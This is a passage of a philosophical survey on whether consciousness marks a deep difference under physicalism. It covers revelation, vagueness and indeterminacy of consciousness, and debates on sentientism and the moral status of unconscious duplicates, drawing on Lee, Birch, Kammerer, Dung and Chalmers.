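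### Pullman's Dust

Lee considers a story that seems to favour arguing from above. In Philip Pullman's trilogy *His Dark Materials*, a golden dust is in some sense the basis of consciousness. Pullman has something like self-consciousness in mind, but Lee asks us to suppose that the dust is the basis of experience. The heroine, Lyra, discovers that the dust is escaping from the world and tries to stop the loss. It would seem perverse for her to decide instead that consciousness must be unimportant if it is only dust.

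Lee thinks the story misleads us because we naturally imagine that the dust causes consciousness, not that it *is* consciousness. This amounts to imagining that property dualism is true. If it were, consciousness would be a fundamental property, and someone arguing from below would also conclude that it was significant. The dust would be significant because it produces consciousness.

This explains why the story is a poor test, but it may not explain our whole reaction. Suppose we add that experience consists in certain movements of the dust. It would still seem odd for Lyra to stop caring whether her friends could feel anything. Pluralists can accept this, since they don't deny that consciousness matters. To test pluralism, we would have to add people in another world whose minds depended in a similar way on silver dust, and who had no experience because they had no golden dust. We can't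 infer from Lyra's concern for her friends whether she should care less about these people.

### What alien scientists might miss about cats

*Aliens versus Materialists (Part II)*, a blog post by Eric Thomson, describes a case in which outside observers seem to miss something important. Unconscious alien scientists study cats until they understand the cat brain at every level of organisation. They discover a system that represents what is currently happening around a cat, and they call a cat "smonscious" when it uses this system. They know smonsciousness is central to how cats make decisions. They can even say that seeing green is like seeing yellow for a cat, if they mean only that both have similar effects in its brain. But they have no idea that cats feel anything. Thomson chose cats rather than humans because the aliens might have learned about experience from humans.

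The antimaterialist in the post argues that the aliens' theory is incomplete because it never mentions that cats have experiences. A materialist can reply that smonsciousness is experience, so the aliens know about it and only lack our way of thinking about it. They might be like someone who knows how every molecule in a gas is moving but has never thought about its temperature. The antimaterialist answers that the aliens have studied every level, so they would not have overlooked anything like temperature, and that they are more like a physicist who claims to have explained Mercury's orbit but doesn't know what it means for a planet to go round a star.

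In the comments, Arnold Trehub suggests that complete physical knowledge of a brain must include knowledge from the inside. Thomson asks why brains should be special when we can know everything about plants and rocks from the outside. He still thinks materialists can reasonably reject the antimaterialist's objection.

The story challenges Lee even if materialism is true. If the aliens lack only a way of thinking about experience, they might still need that way of thinking to judge how much experience matters. A deaf musicologist could know every note of a symphony and know that it makes audiences weep, and still rely on people who can hear to tell her how beautiful it is. She could do this without thinking that its beauty is non-physical. Similarly, the aliens might know exactly what happens in an injured cat but have to ask us how bad it is.

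Lee can say that the aliens don't need our help to judge explanatory power, and this seems right. But Thomson thinks that even an outside account would reveal more than Lee allows. He takes Lee to claim that unconscious scientists would find no natural division between conscious and unconscious brain processes, and he doubts this because neuroscientists have already found clear differences. His point bears on a pluralist who thinks that no one level of the human brain stands out, but not on one who relies only on examples like the 40 Hz alien. The scientists could discover that smonsciousness was the most interesting thing about a cat's brain and still not think that it divided cats from everything else in the universe.

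### What experience reveals about itself

The defender of the intuition could reject Lee's argument earlier by denying that consciousness has a hidden nature. According to the thesis of revelation, having an experience puts us in a position to know what that experience is. Philosophers have used the word "revelation" for several claims. *Consciousness, Revelation, and Confusion* distinguishes six, depending on what experience reveals and on whether the claim is that nothing stays hidden or that nothing misleads us. Applied to pain, they are roughly as follows:

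| What experience reveals | Nothing stays hidden | Nothing misleads us |
|---|---|---|
| That we are in pain | If someone is in pain, introspection will tell her so | If introspection tells someone that she is in pain, she is |
| What pain is like | Anyone in pain can form a concept of what it is like | Only someone who has the experience can form this concept |
| The nature of pain | Reflecting on this concept can reveal the whole nature of pain | Whatever this reflection presents as part of pain's nature really is part of it |

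The two claims about the nature of pain would help the defender most. If feeling pain reveals pain's whole nature, Lee's observer has no advantage over us, and might even know less than we do because it has never felt pain.

But a reductive physicalist can hardly accept these claims. David Lewis argued that if we know exactly what our experiences are, they can't have an essential structure that we don't know about. An experience that seems simple would then have to be simple. Physicalists usually think that pain is a very complicated process and that introspection reveals almost none of it, so they reject revelation, as Lewis did. Dualists and panpsychists also rely on such claims in the zombie argument. Anyone who accepts full revelation will probably have to give up reductive physicalism, and then Lee's conditional argument doesn't apply to them.

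Some panpsychists also need to avoid full revelation. They believe that a human experience consists of vast numbers of tiny experiences had by particles, but we don't notice these when we introspect. *Consciousness, Revelation, and Confusion* proposes a "medium-strength" revelation that would allow for this and still refute physicalism. A physicalist who wants to keep the big difference intuition needs a weaker form of revelation.

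She might say that feeling pain reveals that it is bad, but not what pain consists in. We can taste that milk has gone off without knowing any chemistry, so we can learn an important fact about a thing without learning its nature. She would have to explain how we detect the badness. Perhaps pain is bad partly because it makes us want it to stop, and we can certainly notice that desire.

This weak form of revelation is compatible with physicalism and may be enough to show that pain matters, but it doesn't show that pain matters much more than the alien's counterpart of pain. If pain is bad partly because we want it to stop, the alien's state may be bad for a similar reason, since that state also makes the alien try to end it. If pain is bad only because of how it feels, being in pain may acquaint us with that badness, but it can't show us that unfelt states are never bad in some other way.

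### What each method has to assume

Lee warns that it may be hard to argue about physicalism from a neutral starting point. Suppose someone imagines the difference between conscious and unconscious beings from the inside, decides it is enormous, and uses this as a premise against physicalism, much as Pautz and Cutter do. A reductive physicalist who accepts the demand for third-person ratification can refuse to grant the premise until someone confirms it from the outside.

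The demand itself is open to a similar complaint, because it assumes both that the physical facts determine how significant consciousness is and that someone who knows those facts can recognise its significance. Lee acknowledges that a physicalist might accept only the first assumption. He replies that someone who knows the physical facts can recognise explanatory power, and that this doesn't require every truth to follow from physics by reasoning alone. This is plausible, but he hasn't shown that such a person could also recognise other kinds of significance.

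The top-down method has to assume that our convictions about consciousness are a good guide to its significance, even though they tell us almost nothing about what it is. But Lee's alien could use the same method. It might reflect on its own states, become convinced that they were uniquely significant, and infer that we humans lacked the most important thing in the universe. We can't both be right that our own states are uniquely significant. If each of us is right that our states are highly significant, pluralism looks plausible. A human could insist that only conscious reflection counts as evidence, but the alien would say the same about its own kind of reflection.

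Kowalczyk discusses a similar problem about persons. A relation slightly stricter than the one that unites a person's life would end a little sooner when someone's character changes quickly. In his later work, Johnston argues that for a naturalist, only our use of the word "person" makes the looser relation special, and that how we use a word can't make anything matter ultimately. Kowalczyk replies that the principles connecting persons with physical and mental facts need not be about language. A reductive physicalist finds it harder to give this reply about consciousness. She thinks consciousness just is *P*, so she has no separate principle connecting them that might explain why *P* matters more than its nearest neighbours.

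We may be able to choose between the methods without assuming an answer about consciousness. Suppose an aristocrat thinks he deserves special respect because his blood differs from other people's. If physiologists show him that it doesn't, he should change his mind, because his conviction depended on that belief about his blood. The father comforting his daughter has no such belief about pain, so he can learn what pain consists in and still care about it. This suggests arguing from below when a conviction depends on a belief about the nature of something, and from above when it doesn't.

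The depth claim is a belief about the nature of consciousness, so someone who knows that nature is well placed to assess it. The belief that pain is bad seems more like the father's concern. The belief that the alien's state matters far less than pain is harder to classify. If Lee is right that we discount the zombie's state because we think it is nothing like pain, this belief also depends on what the two states are like, and an outside observer could correct it. Learning the physical facts would not refute someone who insists that only felt states matter, whatever feeling turns out to be, but she would be confidently judging a state she has never been in.

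## Whether there is always a fact about who is conscious

Lee's comparison between the woman and the 40 Hz alien assumes that she is definitely conscious and that the alien definitely isn't. Most people think every creature is either conscious or not. On this view, a lobster dropped into boiling water either feels something or feels nothing, even if nobody can ever find out which. Lee describes a strong intuition that the lights inside a creature must be either on or off, which Michael Antony has called the "intuition of sharpness". Lee thinks this intuition probably helps explain why consciousness seems to mark a deep divide.

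A faint experience is still an experience, so it is not a counterexample to the claim that there is always a fact about who is conscious. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Michael Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* compares it to a dim light, which is still definitely a light. For example, a patient coming round from an anaesthetic might be dimly aware of a voice without knowing whose it is or where she is, but she is having an experience, so there is definitely something it is like to be her.

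Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, argues that some cases are in between in a stricter sense, in that it is neither determinately true nor determinately false that there is something it is like to be the creature. It would not be quite right to say either that a patient in such a state was having a hazy experience or that she wasn't.

### Removing one neuron at a time

Physicalists have trouble with the intuition of sharpness because brains can differ by very small steps. Imagine a long series of brains. The first, *B*₀, belongs to a woman who is wide awake and watching a dog. *B*₁ is exactly like it except that one neuron is missing, *B*₂ lacks one more, and so on until *B*ₙ, which has so few neurons left that it clearly has no experience. If every brain in the series is either definitely conscious or definitely unconscious, then somewhere there must be a neighbouring pair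 such that

*B*ₖ is conscious and *B*ₖ₊₁ is not,

although the two differ by a single neuron. We could also remove that neuron one molecule at a time, and the same reasoning would then place the boundary at a single molecule.

In Chalmers's replacement series, the chips keep the person's functioning the same. Here the woman gradually loses her ability to see, remember and speak, so nobody in the middle of the series has to be badly wrong about her own experience. The only difficulty is saying where the line between conscious and not conscious could fall. For a reductive physicalist, consciousness is a complex property that *B*ₖ has and *B*ₖ₊₁ lacks, and it is hard to think of a plausible candidate for that property.

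Lee makes the same point about physical quantities. If consciousness depends on several quantities that vary continuously, the location of any sharp boundary will be highly arbitrary. Suppose again that consciousness is synchronised firing at about 40 cycles a second. Would 38 cycles be enough? How close in time must the neurons' firings be, and across how much of the brain? A scientist could choose exact values, but nothing in the brain seems to make those values more correct than others very close to them.

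Evolution provides a similar series of cases. In *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, Jonathan Birch (2022) considers the hypothesis that conscious states are patterns of activity supported by certain neurons in the fifth layer of the neocortex, the outer part of a mammal's brain. The neocortex's layers evolved gradually, so some ancestors of mammals probably had a cortex that was neither clearly layered nor clearly unlayered. Birch doubts that better theories will avoid this kind of vagueness, because evolution makes new structures through small changes to old ones.

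Physicalists may not find a sharp boundary to consciousness even in a process that happens suddenly, because a rapid change can still have intermediate stages. According to global workspace theory, we become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it to many systems at once, and the broadcast starts with a rapid spread of activity called "ignition". Schwitzgebel's blog post *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* describes possible half-ignitions, in which information reaches some of the processes that could use it but not others. Engineers could build an artificial system that worked like this all the time. Schwitzgebel adds that nearly every property with a complex physical or functional basis, such as baldness, greenness or happiness, has borderline cases.

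Schwitzgebel presents the general problem as a choice between four views:

- Nothing is conscious.
- Everything is conscious.
- There is a sharp boundary somewhere along what looks like a continuum.
- Consciousness is vague and has borderline cases.

He thinks mainstream naturalists should reject the first three. Strong illusionists accept the first, and some panpsychists accept something close to the second, so the argument will not persuade them. But a physicalist who believes that people are conscious and stones are not must choose between a sharp boundary and a vague one, and the series of brains makes the sharp boundary look arbitrary.

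Dualists may also have to accept that there is not always a fact about who is conscious. Dung reports Antony's view that consciousness is vague on any theory, including a dualist one, unless its physical correlate belongs to fundamental physics. For example, a law of nature that linked experience to synchronised firing would seem to be as vague as the word "synchronised". A dualist could instead believe in a law with an exact threshold, but she would then have to accept an apparently arbitrary number in the basic laws of nature.

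### Whether we can imagine a borderline case

People who believe in a sharp boundary usually answer that a borderline experience is inconceivable. If we try to imagine one, we imagine some experience, perhaps a faint grey blur or a muffled sound. If we take that away, we are imagining nothing at all.

Schwitzgebel's *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021) replies that this is an unfair test. To pass it, we would have to imagine the definite felt qualities of something that doesn't definitely have any. Nobody could do that even if borderline cases were common, so our failure is not evidence that there are none.

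Lee supports this reply by pointing out that we can't imagine being completely unconscious "from the inside" either, because there is nothing there to imagine. Yet people are unconscious every night in dreamless sleep. He thinks both failures probably have more to do with this way of imagining than with consciousness. This answers the objection well, but it gives no positive reason to believe in borderline cases. That has to come from physicalism and the series of brains.

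Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, defends sharpness without asking us to imagine a borderline experience from within. He begins with how people recognise borderline cases of ordinary words. If someone tells us that a man has a few hundred hairs spread thinly over his scalp, we can see why it is unclear whether to call him bald. Simon argues roughly as follows:

- For every borderline case of a word, there is a description that would show any sufficiently competent speaker what makes it a borderline case.
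- Zombies are conceivable, so whatever physical description someone gives of a creature, we can conceive of a creature that fits it and definitely has no experience.
- A description that might fit a definite zombie doesn't show us what makes something a borderline case of consciousness, and no other description would do so either.
- So there are no borderline cases of consciousness.

Type-A physicalists will deny that zombies are conceivable, so the argument is more uncomfortable for type-B physicalists, who accept that they are. Lee notices the same peculiarity of the word "conscious" but concludes only that if consciousness is vague, it is a very special example of vagueness. Two people who knew every physical fact about a creature could still disagree completely about whether it was conscious, whereas two people who could see every hair on a man's head would agree that he was borderline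 bald.

A type-B physicalist can explain why the word "conscious" would be special. We learn the word "bald" by looking at heads, so we know which facts about hair matter. On her view, our way of thinking about experience gives us no information about neurons, so we could not recognise a borderline case from its physical description even if consciousness did fade out gradually along the series. Simon's first premise may therefore be true of most words but not of "conscious".

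Tye has drawn a more radical conclusion. Schwitzgebel recalls in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021) that Tye used to defend, though not in detail, the view that consciousness is vague. Birch says that in more recent work Tye takes this vagueness to have surprising metaphysical consequences and even to give some support to a view with elements of panpsychism. Panpsychism might help because, if some element of consciousness already belongs to the basic constituents of matter, we don't need to find the first animal in which it appeared. But accepting this means giving up the idea that a sharp line separates us from the rest of nature, which is what made sharpness seem important.

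### Two candidates for one word

The series of brains makes consciousness look vague because the property fades out gradually. There could also be no fact about whether a creature is conscious if the word "conscious" doesn't pick out just one property. Even if each property it might refer to had a sharp boundary, there would be no fact about whether a creature that had one of these properties and lacked another was conscious.

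Papineau argued in *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002) that this is our situation, and Birch develops the argument. It applies to type-B physicalists and starts from how they think the concept of consciousness gets its reference. We usually pick things out partly through true beliefs about them. For example, someone who knows that platypuses are egg-laying mammals is thinking about platypuses partly because this is true of them. But people tend to believe that consciousness is simple, indescribable and impossible to explain physically, and a type-B physicalist thinks that many of these beliefs are false. The remaining beliefs, such as the belief that we can often remember our experiences, aren't enough to pick out a single property. We can't rely on experts either, as we do with a word like "arthritis", because textbooks explain consciousness by referring us back to our own experience.

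So the type-B physicalist has to say that our concept refers to whatever we track when we apply it to ourselves. A man judges that he is experiencing the blue of the sky and that he isn't experiencing the digestion of his breakfast. Scientists could try to find out which property the states he counts as experiences have and the others lack. Birch's point is that they would find at least two:

- *F*, a functional property, such as being information that the brain broadcasts widely.
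- *N*, the neuronal mechanism that carries out this function in human beings.

In people, every state that has *F* also has *N*. Nothing in our concept, or in how we use it, makes it refer to one property rather than the other. Block and Papineau both think we can't tell whether consciousness belongs to the functional or the neural level, but Block assumes there is a fact we can't discover, while Papineau thinks there is no such fact.

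This makes no difference for humans, but it matters a great deal for other animals. There is good evidence that human conscious experience is closely connected with the neocortex, which evolved after mammals had separated from other animals. All mammals might therefore have *N*, but other animals are unlikely to have it. *F* could be much more widespread, because other animals might have evolved different mechanisms for the same function. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, for instance, would not be surprised to find a global workspace in many birds and fish.

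| | Functional property *F* | Neuronal property *N* | Conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crow or octopus that evolved the same function separately | Yes | No | No fact of the matter |
| Silicon machine that performs the function | Yes | No | No fact of the matter |
| Stone | No | No | No |

Birch calls the vagueness in the series of brains mild and this second kind of indeterminacy radical. If consciousness is a natural kind with slightly vague boundaries, few existing species are likely to be borderline cases. All living mammals definitely have a neocortex, for example. But if it is indeterminate whether the word "consciousness" refers to *F* or *N*, there may be no fact about whether most of the disputed animals are conscious, including birds, fish, crabs, insects and octopuses.

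Peter Carruthers reaches a similar conclusion by comparing our concept of consciousness to a woman's phrase, "that sort of neighbourhood". Where she lives, the places she describes this way all have little poverty and few guns. In another country, some neighbourhoods have little poverty but many guns. We could find out whether her phrase applies to them by taking her there and seeing what she says. Carruthers thinks we can't do the same for consciousness in an octopus, because a person would have to introspect the octopus's states as if they were her own. He thinks there is no fact about what the person would then judge.

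Nicholas Shea has suggested another way to choose between the candidates. Suppose the woman also predicts that someone will soon pick up the litter, because it's "that sort of neighbourhood". If her predictions succeed because the residents are well off, and guns have nothing to do with it, her phrase probably refers to the lack of poverty. Similarly, we expect to remember what we saw consciously but not what we saw unconsciously, so perhaps consciousness is whichever property explains why such predictions come true.

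Birch answers that *F* and *N* are too closely related for this to work. We can explain why people remember what they consciously see by describing how broadcasting leads to memory, or by describing how the neurons that do the broadcasting affect the neurons that store memories. Both explanations are good and complement each other. We could separate *F* from *N* only by studying creatures that have *F* without *N*, but to count successful predictions about their experiences, we would already have to assume that they had experiences. Birch's answer seems right as long as we consider only human beings. Phillips's preference for more general theories would favour *F*, but it might not show what the word "conscious" already means.

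### Kammerer's argument and Dung's reply

Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience. Facing up to the probable insignificance of phenomenal consciousness*, extends the problem beyond a choice between two levels. His argument is meant to apply to any reductive physicalist who accepts that introspection partly misleads us:

- Nothing has all the features that introspection attributes to experience, so "consciousness" must refer to the real process that best matches our introspective judgements.
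- Other creatures never have exactly this process. Theirs resemble it in some respects and differ in others, both in overall organisation and in the details.
- Neither our concept nor anything else settles how much resemblance, or which kind, is enough.
- So in many cases there is no fact about whether a creature is conscious.

If a rabbit's brain broadcasts information, but to fewer systems than ours does and to none for language, we would have to decide whether to call this consciousness. Kammerer stresses that even someone who knew everything about the rabbit's brain and ours would still face this decision. He considers the suggestion that our concept of consciousness refers to the most natural property that roughly fits it, but expects several natural properties to fit about equally well. From the conclusion that there isn't always a fact about who is conscious, he argues that consciousness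 can't be what gives a creature a special moral status.

Dung replies that the argument succeeds only if type-B physicalism is true. A type-A physicalist thinks that our concept of consciousness comes with much correct information about what consciousness does. Dung suggests, for example, that a being that reports an object is usually conscious of it, that a machine that merely looks up its answers in a table isn't conscious, and that a brain as complex as ours is normally enough for consciousness. Beliefs like these could fix what "consciousness" refers to without defining it. People picked out water as a clear, odourless liquid that freezes at 0°C, and the word came to refer to H2O, including samples that don't fit that description. Similarly, our beliefs about consciousness might single out one natural property.

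Dung accepts that there would still be borderline cases, since features such as the number of systems that receive a broadcast vary by degrees, but he thinks such cases would be rare. He also points out that type-A physicalists regard consciousness as similar to other high-level properties, such as life, photosynthesis, memory and income. Nobody concludes that there is usually no fact about whether a plant is photosynthesizing just because photosynthesis has gradual boundaries.

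In his 2024 response, Kammerer doubts that our concept of phenomenal consciousness is independent of introspection in the way Dung's reply requires, because its most influential definitions all appeal to the first-person point of view. He then argues that the reply fails even if the concept is independent.

Dung argues, in part, that both philosophers and other people think of consciousness as definitely present or absent, so the word probably refers to something definite. Kammerer compares this to the case of a man who regularly meets "Bob" without realising that "Bob" is really identical twins, Elias and Ernest. The man is sure that Bob is a single person who is always either in the room or not. But his certainty doesn't make the name refer to Elias rather than Ernest, since he has met each of them half the time. The example shows that believing a word has a single definite referent is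 not enough to give it one.

Kammerer also argues that our other beliefs about consciousness don't favour either candidate. The claims about look-up tables and human brains fit both a functional property and a neural one. Many people find it obvious that Block's China brain feels nothing, which favours the neural property. But many also find it obvious that someone would stay conscious if surgeons gradually replaced her neurons with equivalent chips, which favours the functional property. People would weigh these two intuitions differently. If our shared concept were rich enough to settle the matter, Kammerer says, we would expect much less disagreement about which things are conscious.

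The two intuitions don't strictly conflict, because the China brain copies a coarser organisation than the chips do. A functional property that required organisation at the level of neurons would fit both intuitions. Dung could use this to defend a single referent, but crows and octopuses presumably lack our organisation at that level. Anyone confident that these animals feel pain would then have a reason to prefer a more abstract property, and the disagreement would start again. Kammerer therefore seems right that common beliefs don't settle what "consciousness" refers to in the difficult cases, although they may exclude more candidates than he allows.

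Dung also recommends giving up type-B physicalism, because it is controversial and because, together with the indeterminacy it brings, it conflicts with the widely shared belief that consciousness matters morally. Birch thinks it would be wishful thinking to reject a theory of mind just because it creates difficulties for ethics. Which of them is right depends on whether a moral conviction can be evidence about what consciousness is, a question Cutter's argument also raises.

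### Definite answers and deep boundaries

Even if all these arguments fail and there is always a fact about whether a creature is conscious, the depth claim does not follow. A question can have a *determinate* answer and still be empty in Lee's sense. The answer marks a significant boundary only if the question is what he calls *substantive*.

A sharp boundary need not mark a deep difference. In many countries, people legally become adults at midnight on their eighteenth birthday. There is a definite answer to whether someone is an adult at one minute to midnight, but she hardly changes in the next two minutes.

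According to epistemicism, which Timothy Williamson defends, all words have similarly sharp boundaries. On this view, the way people use the word "heap" somehow fixes an exact number of grains at which a collection of sand becomes a heap, although we can't find out what the number is. If epistemicism is true, there is also an exact point in the series of brains at which consciousness stops. But consciousness would then have a sharp boundary for the same reason that heaps do, and nobody thinks the line between heaps and smaller collections is one of the deepest in nature.

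A sharp boundary also has many equally sharp alternatives. Like the community whose word leaves out lobsters, other people might use "conscious" so that it stops applying one brain earlier in the series, and their boundary would be as exact as ours. To show that ours is the important one, a physicalist would have to find something special about it besides its sharpness, and a difference of one neuron is unlikely to provide this. The depth claim would be easier for her to defend if the boundary were vague, since she could then avoid saying that losing one neuron takes a brain across the most important line in reality.

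A vague boundary can separate things that are very different. Noon and midnight differ greatly, even though there is no exact moment at which day becomes night. So the series of brains doesn't show that the difference between a woman in agony and a stone is small. At most, it removes one reason for thinking that the difference is unlike any other.

The indeterminacy that Papineau and Birch describe is a greater threat to the big difference intuition, because the intuition is about functional duplicates. A silicon duplicate of an injured person has the functional property but lacks the neuronal one, so their argument leaves its case undecided. If they are right, the duplicate's state is neither definitely pain nor definitely unfelt, and we can't say that there is a big difference between it and the person's pain.

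Lee relates this indeterminacy to deflationary pluralism. If one property in the human brain were far more natural than its neighbours, the word "consciousness" would probably refer to that property even if our use of the word also fitted others. If several are about equally natural, as some pluralists believe, the word is more likely not to refer to any one of them in particular. But pluralism doesn't require this indeterminacy. Our use of the word might happen to favour the neuronal property, in which case the duplicate would definitely feel nothing. Even then, we would still have to find out whether the property it lacks is any more significant than the one it shares with us.

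## What the difference is worth morally

Suppose a silicon duplicate of an injured person definitely feels nothing. Most people would think we have far less reason to relieve its pain-like state than to relieve the person's pain, and perhaps no reason at all. They judge surgery under anaesthesia, a more familiar case, in the same way. The patient's brain may still enter states that work somewhat like pain, but as Kammerer observes in *Ethics without sentience*, if we are sure she feels nothing, we find these states curious and don't worry much about them.

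Sentientism, the view that phenomenal consciousness plays a special role in grounding value and moral status, would explain both judgements. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers says that a being has moral status if it matters in moral decisions for its own sake, as a dog does and a cup doesn't. It has full moral status if it matters as much as an ordinary human being and in the same way, and partial moral status if it matters for its own sake but to a lesser extent.

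Dung collects other judgements that seem to favour sentientism, but someone who thinks that only function matters would make them too. It is bad if a locked-in patient, who is awake but can't move, feels unhappy, but nobody has this worry about a patient in a coma. Torturing an animal would be much less bad if the animal felt nothing. In each of these examples, function changes along with experience. The anaesthetised patient doesn't want the cutting to stop and won't remember it, and the comatose patient has lost most of her mental abilities. To test sentientism, we need a case in which experience is lost but function stays the same.

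### Choosing whom to save

Chalmers imagines a runaway trolley that is about to hit either one conscious human or five zombies, which are unconscious physical duplicates of humans, and you must choose which. Readers who can't conceive of such zombies can instead imagine unconscious functional duplicates, or unconscious systems that are as much like humans as possible. Many people would save the human. Chalmers agrees, though he is more confident when there is only one zombie on the other track.

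He then asks whether we should save one conscious chicken or a whole planet of humanoid zombies. People disagree about this, and his own intuitions are unclear. In practice he would kill the chicken, partly because he might be wrong about zombies. If there is one chance in a thousand that a zombie matters as much as a chicken, eight billion zombies matter, in expectation, as much as eight million chickens. He also suspects that intelligence and agency might give a being partial moral status without consciousness, since many people think trees have some moral status.

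Chalmers concludes that there is a strong intuitive case that consciousness matters a great deal, and a weaker one that nothing can have moral status without it. But a physicalist should ask why people would sacrifice the zombies. If Geoffrey Lee is right, they would do so because they suppose that a zombie's states are nothing like ours. This is the depth claim, which a physicalist may already have given up. Levy (2024), in *Consciousness ain't all that*, objects more broadly that many accounts on which consciousness underlies moral status beg the question.

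Charles Siewert, in *The Significance of Consciousness* (1998), applies a similar test to our own future. Suppose you permanently lost all experience while your body went on behaving as before, so that your friends noticed nothing and your work still got done. Siewert expects many readers to think this would be little better than death, which suggests that they value experience for its own sake and not only for what it helps them do.

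The case is powerful, but it doesn't settle how we should treat the being that would remain. You might dread the change because you think you would no longer exist, but you could dread being replaced by a stranger for the same reason, and the stranger would plainly have moral status. Chalmers points out, when discussing beings that are conscious but feel no pleasure or pain, that whether we would hate to become something is a different question from whether we may mistreat it.

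### Beings that feel no pleasure or pain

Chalmers calls these beings philosophical Vulcans, after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. They see, think and act consciously, but nothing is ever pleasant or unpleasant for them. They may still want to advance science or help their families, because they judge these things to be important. Chalmers wouldn't choose to become a Vulcan, but he thinks killing one to save an hour's drive would be monstrous, and about as bad as killing a human.

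If he is right, moral status doesn't require *affective* consciousness, which includes pleasure, pain and emotion. He supports this by imagining humans whose pleasures and pains are extremely faint. If these humans matter as much as other people but Vulcans don't, a tiny difference in feeling makes a huge moral difference. If these humans matter much less, then actual people with a narrow emotional range presumably matter less too, which he also finds monstrous.

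One objection is that Vulcans couldn't really want anything. Declan Smithies compares them to Warren Quinn's "radio man", who has an urge to turn on every radio he finds but doesn't enjoy it or see any point in it. He doesn't seem to have a good reason to turn on radios. Chalmers replies that Vulcans do see a point in what they do. He also cites neuroscientists who distinguish wanting from liking and think either can occur without the other.

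This defence creates a difficulty for Chalmers. If Vulcans matter largely because they have goals they think are important, it isn't obvious why an unconscious duplicate with the same goals shouldn't matter. He grants, for the sake of argument, that zombies can have such goals, but he doesn't have the intuition that goals give a zombie moral status. He suggests that a being has to be conscious for other things to have value for it, including things like knowledge and friendship that may be good in ways that go beyond how they feel.

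This suggestion would also explain why experience seems to count for little in one case. Smithies imagines a blob on the ocean floor that has occasional experiences of brightness and no other mental life. He thinks it has no moral status. Chalmers is inclined to think it has some, but is unsure. If consciousness matters mainly because it allows other things to matter, we should expect the moral status of a conscious being with nothing else in its life to be doubtful.

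A physicalist needs to know what it takes for something to mean something *to* a subject. If it takes only noticing the thing, caring about it and organising one's life around it, the duplicate does all of that. If it takes some further relation that only conscious beings have, that relation must also be physical, and the duplicate has a close counterpart of it. Chalmers, who isn't a physicalist, calls his own explanation speculative.

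*Once More, Without Feeling* (Mogensen, 2025) describes another way a being without feelings might have moral status. We owe people help because their lives can go well or badly, but we also owe them respect because they can direct their own lives, even when they choose unwisely. Mogensen imagines an agent called Artemis, perhaps an alien or a robot, who reflects on what is worth doing, judges it fairly accurately and acts on her judgement. He thinks nothing could be good or bad for Artemis if she had no emotions, moods, pleasures or pains, because something can't be good for someone who feels nothing about it. But it might still be wrong to override her choices.

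An unconscious duplicate might therefore have a claim to make its own decisions even if it had no welfare to protect. However, Mogensen also points to plausible views on which autonomy requires consciousness.

Levy thinks we should take seriously the view that functional properties ground moral status. He allows that consciousness may be enough for a being to have some moral value, but says it may not be necessary and may add relatively little. One of his reasons is that accounts based on consciousness can't explain apparent differences in moral status between and within species. Most people think, for instance, that a human matters more than a mouse, although both are probably conscious. A sentientist can reply that human consciousness is richer. Chalmers is somewhat attracted to the view that any consciousness gives partial status and conscious thought gives full status. But if thinking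 gives a human higher status than a mouse, then function already accounts for much of the difference, and a sentientist has to explain why it adds nothing to the duplicate's status.

Chalmers thinks that engineers may build artificial systems with conscious perception or thought before they build any with conscious feelings. If moral status requires the capacity for pleasure or pain, we could use these systems as tools, and builders might leave feelings out to avoid causing harm. If any kind of consciousness is enough, treating them as tools could be a moral catastrophe. He expects that whether moral status requires feeling will matter less for animals, because feeling seems to be among the first forms of consciousness to evolve.

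### Kammerer's argument from justification

Much of sentientism's appeal comes from our experience of our own pain. Someone with a bad burn doesn't seem to need a moral theory to know that what she feels is bad. Kammerer points out that few other beliefs about value seem so secure. Most ancient Greeks apparently thought slavery wasn't wrong in itself, and Kant thought masturbation was very wrong, so people can be confident about value and still be mistaken. Pain looks like an exception because we seem to be directly aware of its badness.

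Kammerer uses physicalism to challenge this appearance. His argument runs roughly as follows:

- We believe that pain has a special value mainly because this seems obvious when we attend to our own pain.
- If reductive physicalism is true, introspection gives us a seriously mistaken picture of pain. It makes pain seem simple, non-physical and immediately known.
- So if reductive physicalism is true, what seems obvious when we attend to our pain is not a secure basis for believing that it has a special value.

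The argument takes away a reason for the belief without showing that the belief is false, much as learning that a witness was drunk takes away a reason to believe her story. It is therefore more modest than Kammerer's argument from indeterminacy, and it would still apply if there were always a fact about who is conscious. Kammerer allows that it may only weaken our justification, but he thinks that even then our belief in pain's special value would be no more secure than many other moral impressions.

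A sentientist might reply that we don't learn by introspection that pain is bad, since we know that a kind of pain we have never had would be bad. Kammerer agrees, and thinks we know this by applying our concept of pain. But we get this concept from introspecting our own experiences. If those experiences aren't as the concept describes them, we can't rely on the concept to judge what they are worth.

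Strong illusionists reach the conclusion more directly, because phenomenal consciousness can't give anything value if it doesn't exist. They might instead attribute its importance to the physical states that we mistake for phenomenal ones when we introspect, but Kammerer thinks the argument from justification applies to those states too.

### Three forms of sentientism

The strength of the argument depends on how much the sentientist claims. Dung distinguishes weak from strong sentientism, and Kammerer adds a third form, "distinctive sentientism", which he thinks most people have in mind.

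| Form | What it claims | What it implies about an unconscious duplicate's pain-like state |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Experience sometimes contributes to value or moral status in its own right | Nothing; the state might matter as much as pain |
| Distinctive | Experience contributes much more than its closest unfelt counterparts do | The state matters much less than pain |
| Strong | Only experience contributes | The state doesn't matter for its own sake |

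Kammerer uses a comparison with sexism to distinguish weak sentientism from distinctive sentientism. A sexist thinks that men have special rights that women lack. When we reject sexism, we still think that men have rights, but we think they have them because they are human, as women do. Similarly, pain may matter because of some property that its unfelt counterpart also has, such as being a sufficiently complex mental state. Weak sentientism would then be true and distinctive sentientism false.

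Dung sets out to defend only weak sentientism. One of his arguments is that a being in conscious pain seems to have an interest in the pain ending, and that having interests is enough for moral status. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that a being without experience has no interests. He also says that consciousness should have a central role in moral thinking. Weak sentientism can't guarantee that, since it leaves open whether a felt pain is worse than a very similar unfelt state.

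### Whether pain is bad whatever it turns out to be

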